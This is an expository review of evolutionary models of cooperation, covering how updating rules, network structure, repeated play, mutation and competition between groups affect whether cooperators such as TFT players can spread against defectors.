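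Under death-birth updating, the two players at the border never compete with each other, because one of them has to die before the border can move. If the border defector dies, the border cooperator competes for the empty place with the defector on the far side, and wins more often because it earns 1 and that defector earns 0. If the border cooperator dies, the cooperator inside the cluster, which earns 4, competes with the border defector, which earns 3. Both comparisons favour cooperation when b is larger than 2c. A lone cooperator is still at a disadvantage, since it earns −2, but in a large population the later stages of growth outweigh this.

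Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, describe the difference in terms of mortality. Everyone is equally likely to die under death-birth updating, but under birth-death updating an individual with successful neighbours is more likely to be replaced by their offspring, so cooperators shorten their own lives by helping their neighbours. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, found that if everyone has the same number of neighbours, birth-death updating never favours cooperation, whatever the initial arrangement of cooperators and defectors.

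The names of the two rules are misleading, because the order of birth and death is not what matters. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* compares four rules under weak selection:

| First step | Second step | Can selection favour one-round cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| High earners are more likely to reproduce | A random neighbour dies | No |
| Low earners are more likely to die | A random neighbour reproduces | No |
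| A random individual dies | Its high-earning neighbours are more likely to reproduce | Yes |
| A random individual reproduces | Its low-earning neighbours are more likely to die | Yes |

The first and third rows are birth-death and death-birth updating. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak (2007) summarise the pattern in *Evolutionary graph theory* by saying that cooperation needs a random step followed by a step that depends on payoffs. The individuals compared in the second step are then neighbours of the same place, rather than neighbours of each other.

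Real populations probably do not follow either rule strictly. Zukewich and colleagues therefore let each update be death-birth with probability d and birth-death otherwise, and found that selection favours cooperation if b/c exceeds k/d. Only pure birth-death updating rules out cooperation completely, so it is a special case rather than one of two equally plausible ones. Competition between direct neighbours still hinders cooperation in the mixture. On the ring, b = 3 and c = 1 are sufficient only if more than two-thirds of updates are death-birth, and if one in ten is, the benefit must be over 20 times the cost. Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed updating in structured populations*, proved that when everyone has the same number of neighbours, a neutral mutant's chance of taking over is 1/N whatever the mixture, so the effect on cooperators comes entirely from the payoffs.

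### TFT against competitors next door

Under Taylor's condition, helping can spread if the helper ends up with a net gain. Reciprocity can provide that gain, because a TFT player who helps another TFT player gets help back in later rounds. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population*, Nakamaru, Matsuda and Iwasa tested TFT under the second rule in the table, which never favours one-round cooperation. Under this rule, players with low scores are more likely to die, and a random neighbour fills the empty place.

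The payoffs were 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Suppose w = 0.5, so a game lasts two rounds on average. At the border between the two strategies on a ring, the TFT player scores 7 and the ALLD player scores 8. The TFT player is therefore more likely to die, and ALLD advances. With w = 0.8, the scores are 19 and 14, and TFT advances. The two scores are equal at w = 0.6, where the outcome changed in the simulations.

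In a well-mixed population, TFT can resist rare ALLD players when w is above 0.5. The paper separated two reasons for the difference by imagining a population in which the players change places at random after every replacement, but a neighbour of the dead player still fills the gap. In this population TFT needs w above 0.78, because a player can gain by harming a neighbour, who is then more likely to die and leave a place for the player's offspring. ALLD does this every time it exploits a TFT player. When the players stay where they are, TFT players form clusters, and the threshold falls to 0.6. Clustering thus makes up for most, but not all, of the damage from local competition.

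When TFT is rare, it does much better on the ring than in a well-mixed population. At w = 0.8, it spreads only if it starts at more than a seventh of a large well-mixed population. On a long ring, a single TFT player has about a 12.5 percent chance of establishing itself, according to the formula that Nakamaru and her co-authors derived. So the ring makes cooperation easier to start, but impossible to maintain for w between 0.5 and 0.6.

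On a grid where everyone has eight neighbours, the results fell between those for the ring and those for the well-mixed population. Rare TFT players could invade when w was above roughly 0.7. At w = 0.6 on a grid of 100 by 100, TFT took over in all 50 runs if it started with 70 or 90 percent of the places, but ALLD won if TFT started with half or fewer. According to the paper, this dependence on the starting share should disappear on an infinite grid, because each strategy would dominate some areas by chance and the outcome would then depend on how the borders between those areas moved.

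Nakamaru and her colleagues later compared this viability rule, where scores affect survival, with a fertility rule equivalent to death-birth updating, and found the fertility rule more favourable to cooperation. (An earlier paper by Ohtsuki and Nowak reported this comparison the wrong way round, as Ohtsuki and colleagues note in a correction.) Under the fertility rule with w = 0.5, if the ALLD player at the border dies, the TFT player competes for the empty site with a score of 7 against 4 for an ALLD player further away. If the TFT player at the border dies, a TFT player with two TFT neighbours competes with a score of 12 against 8 for the ALLD player at the border. TFT therefore advances, whereas it retreats under the viability rule with the same players, payoffs and clusters.

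In nature, too, some organisms harm their neighbours in order to replace them. Some strains of the bacterium *E. coli* produce a toxin, colicin, to which they are immune. They grow more slowly than strains that do not make it, but they kill nearby competitors and can occupy their space.

### When clusters do not form

The arguments so far take for granted that limited dispersal surrounds cooperators with other cooperators. In 2004, Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli showed that this need not happen if the game is different. In the snowdrift game, a snowdrift blocks the road between two drivers. Each gets a benefit b from a clear road, and clearing it costs c, which they share if both shovel. With b = 3 and c = 1:

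| | Partner shovels | Partner stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Player shovels | b − c/2 = 2.5 | b − c = 2 |
| Player stays in the car | b = 3 | 0 |

A driver does better to stay in the car if the partner shovels, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but to shovel alone rather than stay stuck if the partner does nothing. Cooperators therefore survive in a well-mixed population without structure or repetition. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) gives their share of the population as 1 − c/(2b − c), which is 80 percent here.

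In the snowdrift game, the share of cooperators was often lower on a grid than in a well-mixed population. Hauert (2004), in *Cooperation in structured populations*, explains that compact clusters protect cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the snowdrift game, where the best response to a neighbour is to do the opposite. This is also why cooperation survives in a well-mixed population. A player next to several cooperators does better by defecting, and a player among defectors does better by cooperating, so selection works against clusters of either kind.

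Hauert and Doebeli's result depends on the details of the model. When players can cooperate with some probability instead of always or never, Hauert reports that structure reduces cooperation if all players update at the same time, but increases it if they update one at a time. Under weak selection, Zukewich and colleagues found that structure never inhibits cooperation in the snowdrift game for any mixture of birth-death and death-birth updating. Hauert and Doebeli's result is therefore a reason to doubt that local play helps cooperation in general, but not evidence that local play usually reduces it.

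### How far competition has to reach

Selection never favours helping neighbours without return in Taylor's patches, but it can under death-birth updating, even though offspring in both models stay near their parents and compete nearby. Grafen and Archetti (2008), in *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations*, explain the difference by asking who loses out when an individual receives help, since somebody must if the population size is constant. They measure how far away the losers are in steps of dispersal, where one step is the distance from a parent to its offspring.

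Suppose first that individuals die one at a time. My neighbour got its strategy from one of its own neighbours, so its relatedness to me equals the average relatedness to me of the individuals one step away from it. Under birth-death updating, my neighbour's extra offspring replace those individuals, who therefore lose what my neighbour gains from my help, and the two effects cancel. Under death-birth updating, the individuals that lose out are two steps away from my neighbour and less closely related to me, so selection can favour helping.

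When all adults die at once, two neighbours both got their strategies from elsewhere in the previous generation. Local competition then cancels the gain from helping if the individuals it harms are two steps away, as they are in Taylor's model, because daughters compete with other daughters after dispersal. When generations partly overlap, for example because half the adults survive each breeding season, competition no longer completely cancels the gain from helping a neighbour have more offspring.

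Wider competition makes helping easier. Grafen and Archetti calculated relatedness for a grid of 256 individuals with four neighbours each, who die one at a time. Their results imply these thresholds for one-round cooperation:

| Where the losers are | Value of a neighbour relative to oneself | b/c has to exceed |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the individual helped | slightly below 0 | no ratio is high enough |
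| Two steps away | about 0.24 | about 4.1 |
| Anywhere in the population | 0.49 | about 2 |

*Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* stated the principle simply in 1994. The standard rule for when to help relatives still works if one measures relatedness against local competitors instead of the whole population. By this measure, a sister counts as a stranger if everyone else competing for the same place is also a sister.

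Several changes to the life cycle in Taylor's model let altruism evolve by moving competition further from the helper. In one, from Taylor himself, the young help each other just before they disperse, so many of the extra survivors compete elsewhere. With four mothers on a patch and ten offspring each, helping spreads if the group of 40 gains in total more than four times what the helper loses. The helper's own share of that gain can be as little as a tenth of its loss. According to *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier’s paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition*, overlapping generations and dispersal in groups have a similar effect. Empty places also favour altruism, because successful cooperators can then expand without displacing each other.

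*Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* questions the assumption that daughters leave at a fixed rate. Limited dispersal promotes altruism if crowding makes daughters more likely to leave, and inhibits it if crowding makes them less likely to leave. When dispersal can also evolve in the model, individuals come to leave crowded patches more often, and the extra competition that altruism would cause among relatives disappears. This is a serious objection to treating cancellation as the normal case, because Taylor assumed a fixed rate for simplicity, whereas here selection determines how dispersal responds to crowding.

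### Helping one set of neighbours and copying another

If wider competition helps cooperators, it might seem best to let them help one set of individuals and compete with a different one. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, found the opposite. In their model, each individual plays with h others and competes for empty places through links to g others, and l individuals belong to both sets. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, cooperation in one-round donation games requires

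b/c > hg/l.

With four individuals in each set, the threshold is 4 if the sets are identical, 8 if they share two individuals, and 16 if they share only one. If they share none, selection never favours cooperation. Simulations with 100 and 500 individuals agreed with the formula apart from a small gap that shrank as the population grew.

The reason is that offspring settle only along replacement links, so an individual linked to a cooperator in this way is more likely than average to be a cooperator. An individual linked to a cooperator only through the game is no more likely to cooperate than a random member of the population, so helping it benefits defectors as often as helping a random member would. When people learn from each other, structure therefore helps cooperation if they copy those they play with, but not if they copy others.

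Simulations in *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement* mostly agree, with one exception. In a public goods game, where several players contribute to a common pool, cooperation fell at first as players copied others from further away, but then stopped falling or recovered at greater distances. This happened only when players played with their immediate neighbours.

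Ohtsuki and colleagues' formula also seems to conflict with the finding that wider competition favours cooperation. If an individual plays with four others and competes through links to the same four, the threshold is 4. If it also competes through links to another four, the threshold rises to 8. The extra links spread competition over more individuals, but they also scatter offspring, so a cooperator's partners are less likely to be cooperators. In Grafen and Archetti's comparison, competition spreads while families stay as close together as before.

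If the young of birds that help their neighbours can settle anywhere in the forest, they do not compete with the helper's family. But after one generation, neighbours are no more alike than strangers, so unconditional helpers lose their advantage. If the young instead leave in family groups and settle together on distant territories, they escape local competition and still live next to relatives.

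## The view that repetition and structure need each other

Neighbours usually deal with each other more than once. A bird that warns the owner of the next territory today will probably have the same neighbour tomorrow, and it can stop if the neighbour never warns it in return. The one-round models leave out this reciprocity, and the classic model of TFT does not include the possibility that the two birds, or their young, will later compete for the same space.

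Theorists who combined repeated games with population structure found that together they can support cooperation better than either alone, but they disagree about whether cooperation needs both. The answer depends largely on which strategies can appear. If only TFT and ALLD can, either long games or few neighbours are enough for cooperation. Other strategies can undermine reciprocity, which makes structure more important.

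### TFT and ALLD on a network

Ohtsuki and Nowak placed TFT and ALLD players on a network where everyone has k neighbours and plays the repeated game with each of them. For large populations and weak selection, they worked out how high b/c has to be for TFT to succeed in five different senses. Four are the conditions already given for the well-mixed population. The fifth is dominance, which means that selection favours TFT at every share, so there is no invasion barrier. With four neighbours and w = 0.5, their method gives these thresholds:

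| b/c has to exceed | Well-mixed | Birth-death | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT is stable against rare ALLD players | 2 | 2.33 | 1.63 |
| A lone ALLD player is at a disadvantage | 2.5 | 2.71 | 1.77 |
| TFT has the larger basin of attraction | 3 | 3 | 1.86 |
| Selection favours a lone TFT player | 4 | 3.4 | 1.97 |
| TFT dominates ALLD | never | 5 | 2.33 |

With b = 3 and c = 1, TFT meets all five conditions under death-birth updating, but only the first two in the other columns. For any w and any k of at least three, the stability conditions in the first row are:

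- well-mixed: b/c > 1/w
- birth-death: b/c > (k − w)/[(k − 1)w]
- death-birth: b/c > (k² − w)/[(k² − k − 1)w + k]

Both network conditions approach 1/w as the number of neighbours grows. If w = 0, the death-birth condition becomes b/c > k, the rule for one-round games, and no benefit is large enough to satisfy the other two. "Stable" has a slightly different meaning on a network, namely that a small share of ALLD players cannot spread even after they have had time to form clusters.

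Death-birth updating makes TFT easier both to establish and to keep stable. Birth-death updating makes TFT easier to establish but harder to keep stable, and counting the neighbours of the players who compete explains why. With b = 2.2, c = 1 and w = 0.5, two TFT players earn 2.4 each per game, and an ALLD player earns 2.2 against a TFT player. With four TFT partners, a TFT player earns 9.6 and an ALLD player 8.8, so rare ALLD players die out in a well-mixed population.

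On the network, an ALLD player at the edge of a small cluster has on average one ALLD neighbour and three TFT neighbours, so it earns 3 × 2.2 = 6.6. Under birth-death updating it competes with a neighbouring TFT player, which has three TFT neighbours and one ALLD neighbour and earns 3 × 2.4 − 1 = 6.2. ALLD therefore spreads. Compared with the well-mixed case, each competitor has an ALLD neighbour in place of a TFT one. This lowers the ALLD player's payoff by 2.2 and the TFT player's by 3.4, because the TFT player misses the 2.4 it would earn with another TFT player and also loses 1 against ALLD.

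The network helps TFT when it is rare. In a well-mixed population, rare TFT players always do worse than ALLD players, so TFT can never dominate. On the network, a TFT player at the edge of a small cluster has one TFT neighbour on average. With b = 6, it earns 10 from this neighbour and loses 3 to the others, for a total of 7. The ALLD player next to it earns 6 from exploiting it, so TFT spreads.

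Players at a border thus face a more even mix of the two strategies than there is in the population as a whole. This is why birth-death updating moves all the thresholds in the table towards 3, the value at which TFT and ALLD do equally well when each makes up half the population.

Under death-birth updating, players competing for an empty place need not be neighbours. With b = 2.2 and ALLD rare, a competing TFT player had 3.75 TFT neighbours on average and earned 8.75, while a competing ALLD player had 2.75 such neighbours and earned 6.05. The TFT player no longer loses payoff from having its competitor as a neighbour, and the ALLD player still has fewer TFT players to exploit because ALLD players cluster together.

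### How much each part adds

The thresholds for selection to favour a lone TFT player show how far few neighbours can replace long games. Ohtsuki and Nowak calculated these values of b/c for death-birth updating:

| Average number of rounds | 3 neighbours | 10 neighbours | 100 neighbours | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (w = 0.1) | 2.67 | 7.21 | 21.72 | 28 |
| 2 (w = 0.5) | 1.72 | 2.79 | 3.83 | 4 |
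| 10 (w = 0.9) | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.32 | 1.33 |

In Ohtsuki and Nowak's model, very short games allow cooperation at a moderate b/c when each player has three neighbours, and the number of neighbours hardly matters when games last ten rounds. Structure and repetition help each other in this model, but Ohtsuki and Nowak conclude from these results that either is sufficient if it is strong enough.

The number of neighbours matters more if having more partners to keep track of causes players to make more mistakes. Ohtsuki and Nowak considered an endless game in which TFT players choose the wrong move a quarter of the time with ten partners, less often with fewer, and up to half the time with very many. Two such players eventually spend equal time in all four outcomes, so they earn only half of what full cooperation would bring. Under death-birth updating, a lone TFT player then needs b/c above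 1.29 with three neighbours, 2.79 with ten and 23.5 with a hundred. Much of the advantage of having few neighbours comes from having few partners, wherever they live.

### What happens when some players always cooperate

A population of reciprocators can also produce players who always cooperate (ALLC), whom ALLD players easily exploit. Tarnita, Wage and Nowak (2011), in *Multiple strategies in structured populations*, studied weak selection among all three strategies, with mutation constantly producing new players of each kind. They asked when selection opposes ALLD, meaning that ALLD makes up less than a third of the population in the long run.

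In a large well-mixed population with rare mutations, their condition is

b/c > (3m + 1)/(m − 1),

where m is the average number of rounds. With ten rounds, b/c has to exceed 3.44. Without ALLC, the corresponding threshold for ten rounds is 1.22. Even in a game without end, b/c has to exceed 3, so the running example of b = 3 and c = 1 fails however often the players meet.

The paper adds structure by dividing the population into sets, which could be islands or institutions. Individuals play only within their own set but compete with the whole population, so local competition does not weaken the effect of structure. Offspring usually stay in the parent's set. When b = 2, c = 1 and one offspring in every 2N births changes sets, where N is the population size, neither repetition nor structure is enough alone. Repetition alone requires b/c above 3, and structure alone requires b/c above 3.8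 even with infinitely many sets. With enough rounds and enough sets, selection opposes ALLD at b/c = 2.

This result holds only for some parameter values. If offspring change sets ten times as often, the threshold for structure alone falls to 1.23 and repetition is no longer necessary. Frequent mutation removes the effect of structure, because offspring then often use a different strategy from the other members of their set.

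### Indirect invasion

Even rare ALLC mutants can eventually allow ALLD to invade a population of TFT players. Everyone cooperates in a mixture of TFT and ALLC, so both strategies earn the same and the share of ALLC rises and falls by chance. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, each player earns 20 per game. An ALLD mutant earns 3 from each TFT player and 30 from each ALLC player, so it averages more than 20 once ALLC makes up over 63 percent of the population. In a population of 100, the descendants of a single ALLC mutant have about a one in 63 chance of becoming that common before they die out. If such mutants keep appearing, the descendants of one will eventually become common enough for ALLD to spread.

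*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* uses this example to explain indirect invasion, in which a neutral mutant spreads by chance and lets in a second mutant that could not have invaded alone. Even where TFT can resist ALLD, this sequence of two mutants can invade it. According to the paper, every strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is vulnerable to indirect invasion if players make no mistakes and any strategy can appear.

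A population of defectors can therefore be invaded too. Suppose everyone plays ALLD and a mutant appears that defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Against ALLD it always defects and earns 0 like everyone else, so it can also become common by chance. An ALLC player who meets it loses 1 in the first round, then gains 18 from mutual cooperation, for a total of 17. Once enough players use the copying strategy, ALLC can spread where it would previously have died out.

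*Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (van Veelen, García and colleagues, 2012) studied how these invasions affect cooperation when there is no fixed list of strategies. It represented each strategy as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the moves in the last round determine the next state. ALLC and ALLD need one state each, and TFT needs two, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Mutation could produce any finite automaton, of any size, including larger ones that count rounds, forgive a single defection or punish for exactly three rounds.

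Without population structure, the simulated populations kept switching between cooperation and defection, and defection was substantially more frequent. This challenges the idea that repetition is enough to explain cooperation. A long game makes many cooperative strategies resistant to ALLD, but it doesn't stop neutral mutants from replacing them.

How much such a population cooperates depends on how quickly paths into and out of cooperation open. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* therefore argues that how new strategies arise matters more than how intelligent the players are, since even clever strategies have neutral mutants.

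### How a little assortment changes the cycle

Van Veelen and colleagues then added assortment. A small amount was enough for selection to favour high levels of cooperation, mostly through strategies that respond to what the partner does.

The running example suggests how this works. Suppose rare mutants play a share p of their games with each other. As Axelrod and Hamilton's calculation showed, TFT can invade ALLD directly if p is above 1/21, without waiting for a neutral mutant to open the way. Assortment also makes it harder for ALLD to return, because ALLD players waste some of their games on each other:

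| Share of a rare mutant's games with its own kind | Share of ALLC at which ALLD can invade |
|---|---|
| 0 | above 63% |
| 10% | above 71% |
| 30% | above 95% |
| more than 33% | never |

With a small amount of assortment (p = 0.1), cooperation can still collapse almost as easily as before, but a population of defectors no longer lasts. Preventing periods of defection altogether requires as much assortment as cooperation needs when players have no memory.

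Like Axelrod and Hamilton's calculation, this one leaves out local competition, so it applies best to people or animals who mix with their own kind but compete more widely.

*Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012), the Max Planck Society's summary of the work, gives García's recipe for human cooperation as "a bit of structure and a lot of repetition". It also reports that when structure is strong enough to support cooperation in one-round games, more repetition can reduce cooperation, because reciprocity can protect uncooperative as well as cooperative behaviour.

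For example, suppose the players in a population defect for the first nine rounds and then cooperate, but only with partners who also defected in all nine. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, they earn about 7.7 per game. Now suppose a few TFT players arrive and play 40 percent of their games with each other. This much assortment would let cooperators spread in a one-round game. Here, the TFT players earn 20 from each other but lose 1 against everyone else, because the residents never cooperate with a partner who cooperated in the first round. The TFT players average 7.4, less than the residents' 7.7, so they disappear, and the population goes on defecting in more than half of its rounds.

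### Can repetition succeed without structure after all?

Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, reached a very different conclusion about well-mixed populations. In his simulations, each individual plays an infinitely long game with one randomly chosen partner per generation, and may also be chosen by others. It then compares its payoff with that of a random role model, and is more likely to copy the role model's strategy if the role model earned more. With a small probability, the mutation rate, it adopts a random new strategy instead.

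When Nowak simulated 100 individuals with a mutation rate of 0.01 percent, the population's payoff stayed low in many prisoner's dilemmas, especially donation games. With 1,000 individuals and a mutation rate of 1 percent, the population reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma he tried, even with strategies that remember only one round.

Nowak examined the donation game more closely with a cost of 95 percent of the benefit, so that b/c was only 1.05. He counted a population as cooperative from when its average payoff rose above 90 percent of the maximum until it fell below 70 percent. Populations of 1,000 under strong selection spent nearly all their time in a cooperative state if the mutation rate was between 0.5 and 5 percent, but spent more time defecting than cooperating if it was below 0.01 percent. Above 5 percent, so many players used random strategies that selection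 could no longer keep the population in either state.

A higher mutation rate shortens periods of defection because TFT-like mutants appear sooner, but its effect on cooperation depends on population size. Cooperation usually ends when reciprocators drift towards strategies that are too lenient, much as TFT players give way to ALLC in an indirect invasion. In a population of 100, more mutation makes cooperation end sooner, but in a population of 1,000 it can maintain a variety of cooperative strategies that slows the drift. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* had already found a benefit from intermediate mutation rates in smaller populations, but Nowak found that the range of favourable rates was much wider in large ones.

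Nowak's assumptions differ from those of van Veelen's team. His strategies depend on only the last one or two rounds, whereas an automaton can keep track of a game for much longer. His players also make occasional mistakes, since no strategy cooperates with a probability below 0.01 percent or above 99.99 percent. TFT and ALLC therefore no longer earn exactly the same, which removes the strict neutrality that the proof of indirect invasion relies on. With 1,000 individuals and a mutation rate of 1 percent, about ten new strategies also arrive in every generation, so the population never consists of a single strategy.

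The two results are compatible because cooperation can continue even if every strategy eventually loses its place, provided another cooperative strategy takes over. Nowak's simulations therefore show that repetition does not always need structure, though the conditions were demanding. A mutation rate of 1 percent per generation is high for an inherited behaviour, but less so when people sometimes try something new. Many animals also live in groups far smaller than 1,000. Repetition alone did poorly in Nowak's simulations too when populations were small and new strategies were rare, so a little structure could make the most difference in such populations.

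### One formula for both mechanisms

Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, found a way to separate the contribution of the network from that of the strategies. Their model allows any network and strategies with any length of memory. A randomly chosen individual copies one of its neighbours, favouring those with high payoffs, or very rarely tries a random strategy. They count cooperation as successful if players cooperate in more than half of all moves in the long run.

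Under weak selection, the threshold for b/c is

(Lτ + 1)/(τ + L).

Here τ is the threshold for one-round games on the same network, and L describes the set of strategies that players can use. A smaller L means that repetition helps more. For infinitely long games without mistakes, Sun and colleagues calculated two values of L:

- L = 5 if players respond only to the partner's last move. There are eight such rules, including TFT, ALLC and ALLD, since a rule specifies a first move, a response to cooperation and a response to defection.
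- L = 529/239, or about 2.2, if players respond to both their own and their partner's last move. This set has 32 rules and includes WSLS.

The formula gives these thresholds for networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours:

| Population | One round | Partner's last move | Both players' last moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large, 4 neighbours | 4 | 2.33 | 1.59 |
| Very large, 10 neighbours | 10 | 3.4 | 1.89 |
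| 50 individuals, 10 neighbours | 16 | 3.86 | 2.00 |
| 50 individuals, 30 neighbours | none | 5.17 | 2.24 |
| Very large, well-mixed | none | 5 | 2.21 |

Sun and colleagues simulated populations of 50 in which each individual had 10 or 30 neighbours, and the results agreed with the theory. They also confirmed the theory on networks where some individuals have many more neighbours than others.

Swapping L and τ leaves the formula unchanged, so structure and repetition contribute in the same way. In a very large well-mixed population, where structure does not help, the threshold is L. If repetition does not help, L is infinite and the threshold is τ. When L and τ are both larger than 1, the combined threshold is lower than either.

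In the first row of the table, cooperation requires both the network and repetition if players respond only to their partner's last move. With b = 3 and c = 1, b/c is 3, but it would have to exceed 4 with the network alone and 5 with repetition alone. Together they lower the threshold to 2.33, so cooperation succeeds. If players also take their own last move into account, the threshold for repetition alone is only 2.21, so the network helps but isn't necessary.

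The threshold for cooperation through repetition alone always depends on which strategies are included, as results for infinitely long games in well-mixed populations show. When only TFT and ALLD compete, TFT has the larger basin of attraction whenever b exceeds c. With ALLC added, selection opposes ALLD only if b/c is above 3. With all eight rules that respond to the partner's last move, cooperation requires b/c above 5. The three results measure success slightly differently, but not enough to explain such a large increase. Many of the additional strategies reciprocate poorly, and some even defect after the partner cooperates and cooperate after the partner defects.

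The formula also covers small or dense networks where τ is negative. In one-round games on these networks, cooperation cannot succeed however large the benefit, but selection can favour spite, where individuals lower their own payoff to harm others. Repetition makes cooperation possible if τ is below −L. For example, τ is −8 in a network of six individuals with four neighbours each. With repetition, the threshold is 13 if players respond only to their partner's last move and 2.9 if they respond to both players' last moves.

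### Mistakes and longer memory

Mistakes can remove the benefit of repetition completely. If players respond only to the partner's last move and follow their rule strictly, L jumps from 5 to infinity as soon as there is any chance of a mistake. The threshold then returns to τ, as if the game had only one round. Two TFT players who sometimes make mistakes cooperate in only half the rounds of an infinitely long game. Of these strict rules, only unconditional cooperation still produces nearly full cooperation, and ALLD exploits it. The change is abrupt because even a very rare mistake will eventually happen if the game never ends. In shorter games, rare mistakes do less damage.

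Rules that use both players' last moves work better, because they still support cooperation when mistakes are rare. When mistakes are frequent, however, L becomes negative and repetition makes cooperation harder than in one-round games. If players cooperate with certain probabilities instead of following strict rules, L rises gradually with the rate of mistakes.

Sun and colleagues also found that longer memory helps only if the players are likely to meet again. In infinitely long games without mistakes, L falls with every additional round that players can remember. In short games there is little to remember, and strategies with short memories do better. Similarly, keeping track of one's own moves is an advantage in long games with few mistakes, but responding only to the partner works better in short games or when mistakes are common. Strict rules usually support more cooperation than probabilistic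 ones. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) likewise found that a larger memory typically helps cooperation and that randomness in strategies can harm it.

The formula assumes weak selection, so simulations in which payoffs matter more are a useful comparison. In *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity*, Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues (2013) placed 10,000 players on a grid, each with four neighbours. Every player started with two random probabilities of cooperating, one for after the partner cooperated and one for after the partner defected. Players then tended to copy neighbours with higher payoffs.

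Cooperation became almost complete even in a game equivalent to a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. At first it declined, because defectors exploited players who cooperated too readily. Players who usually returned cooperation then formed compact clusters, which expanded until they covered the grid. By the end, players nearly always cooperated after their co-player cooperated and hardly ever after their co-player defected, much like TFT. Cooperation began to decline slowly only when the payoff for exploiting a cooperator was more than 2.8 times the payoff for mutual cooperation. Players cooperated less when they had more neighbours, as in Ohtsuki and Nowak's model.

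Miyaji and colleagues' simulations show that reciprocators can take over a grid under stronger selection. But players could copy only strategies present at the start, so the simulations do not test whether a steady supply of new mutants would later bring defection back.

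## The view that groups matter through competition between them

On Taylor's patches, helpful females raise more daughters, but the daughters then compete with each other for a fixed number of places. The outcome can differ if a successful group grows, splits and takes the place of another group. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* (Puurtinen and Mappes, 2008) traces this idea to Charles Darwin, who proposed in 1871 that competition between groups could have favoured traits such as courage and faithfulness.

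### Losing within groups and winning between them

Take two groups of ten, in which everyone plays one round of the donation game with each of the other nine members. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are:

| | A cooperator earns | A defector earns | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with nine cooperators | 15 | 27 | 16.2 |
| Group with one cooperator | −9 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Average over both groups | 12.6 | 5.4 | 9 |

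In each group, a defector earns 12 more than a cooperator. Over both groups together, cooperators earn more than twice as much as defectors, because nine of the ten cooperators live in the better group. If payoffs determine the number of offspring, cooperators become rarer in each group but more common in the population.

This can't last on its own, because defectors will eventually take over both groups. Cooperation lasts only if groups keep differing from each other and the cooperative ones replace others before being taken over by defectors. Splitting can renew the differences, since one half of a mixed group may by chance receive most of its cooperators. Migration tends to remove the differences, but groups may not need to be very closed. According to *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012), even rare altruists have a good chance of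 ending up together in some groups, where they gain a lot if several altruists achieve more together than separately.

### How many groups cooperation needs

In *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (2006), Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak calculated when cooperative groups win. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues describe the model in detail in *Group selection and kin selection* (2007). The model has m groups, each with up to n members. At every step one individual reproduces, with a chance proportional to its payoff, and the offspring joins the parent's group. If the group then has more than n members, it splits in two with probability q and a random group dies out. With probability 1 − q, the group stays whole and a random member of it dies. Cooperative groups grow faster and therefore split more often, although only individuals have payoffs.

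Suppose that selection is weak and splitting is rare. One strategy then takes over each group before the next split, so a lone cooperator's descendants have to succeed twice:

- They must take over their own group. A defector there saves c and has one more cooperator among its n − 1 partners, so it earns c + b/(n − 1) more per game than a cooperator. This reduces the cooperator's chance of taking over from the neutral value of 1/n, by a proportion s[(n − 1)c + b]/2, where s is the intensity of selection.
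- Their group must then take over the population. Its members earn b − c more than those of a group of defectors. This raises the group's chance above the neutral value of 1/m, by a proportion s(m − 1)(b − c)/2.

Selection favours cooperation if the gain is larger than the loss, that is, if (m − 1)(b − c) > (n − 1)c + b. This simplifies to

b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2),

or about 1 + n/m if there are many groups. With b = 3, c = 1 and groups of up to ten, cooperation needs at least eight groups. Small groups help because a cooperator has fewer defectors to overcome at the start, and having many groups gives a cooperative group more to win.

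Migration makes the condition stricter. If an offspring moves to another group with probability μ, and both m and n are large, b/c has to exceed about

1 + n/m + μ/q.

Migration raises the threshold that b/c must exceed, because defectors who move into a cooperative group are more likely to take it over than cooperators who move into a group of defectors. With 20 groups of up to ten, the threshold is 1.5 without migration, 2.5 if offspring are as likely to move as a full group is to split, and 3.5 if they are twice as likely to move. So b = 3 and c = 1 are enough in the first two cases but not in the third.

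### Is group selection a form of kin selection?

Traulsen and Nowak presented group selection as a distinct process, and Nowak listed it separately from kin selection in his review of five ways cooperation could evolve. Traulsen and Nowak doubted that kin selection methods could produce their condition. Those methods usually test whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable, which isn't enough to determine what happens in a finite population.

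Lehmann and colleagues answered by deriving the same condition from kin selection. Like Taylor, they calculated the effect of helping on inclusive fitness, but for a finite population. Splits and migrations are so rare in the model that, by the time one happens, all members of a group descend from a single ancestor and relatedness within the group is 1, the highest possible value. In their view, kin selection is at work whenever individuals interact locally and don't move far, and giving it a second name only causes confusion.

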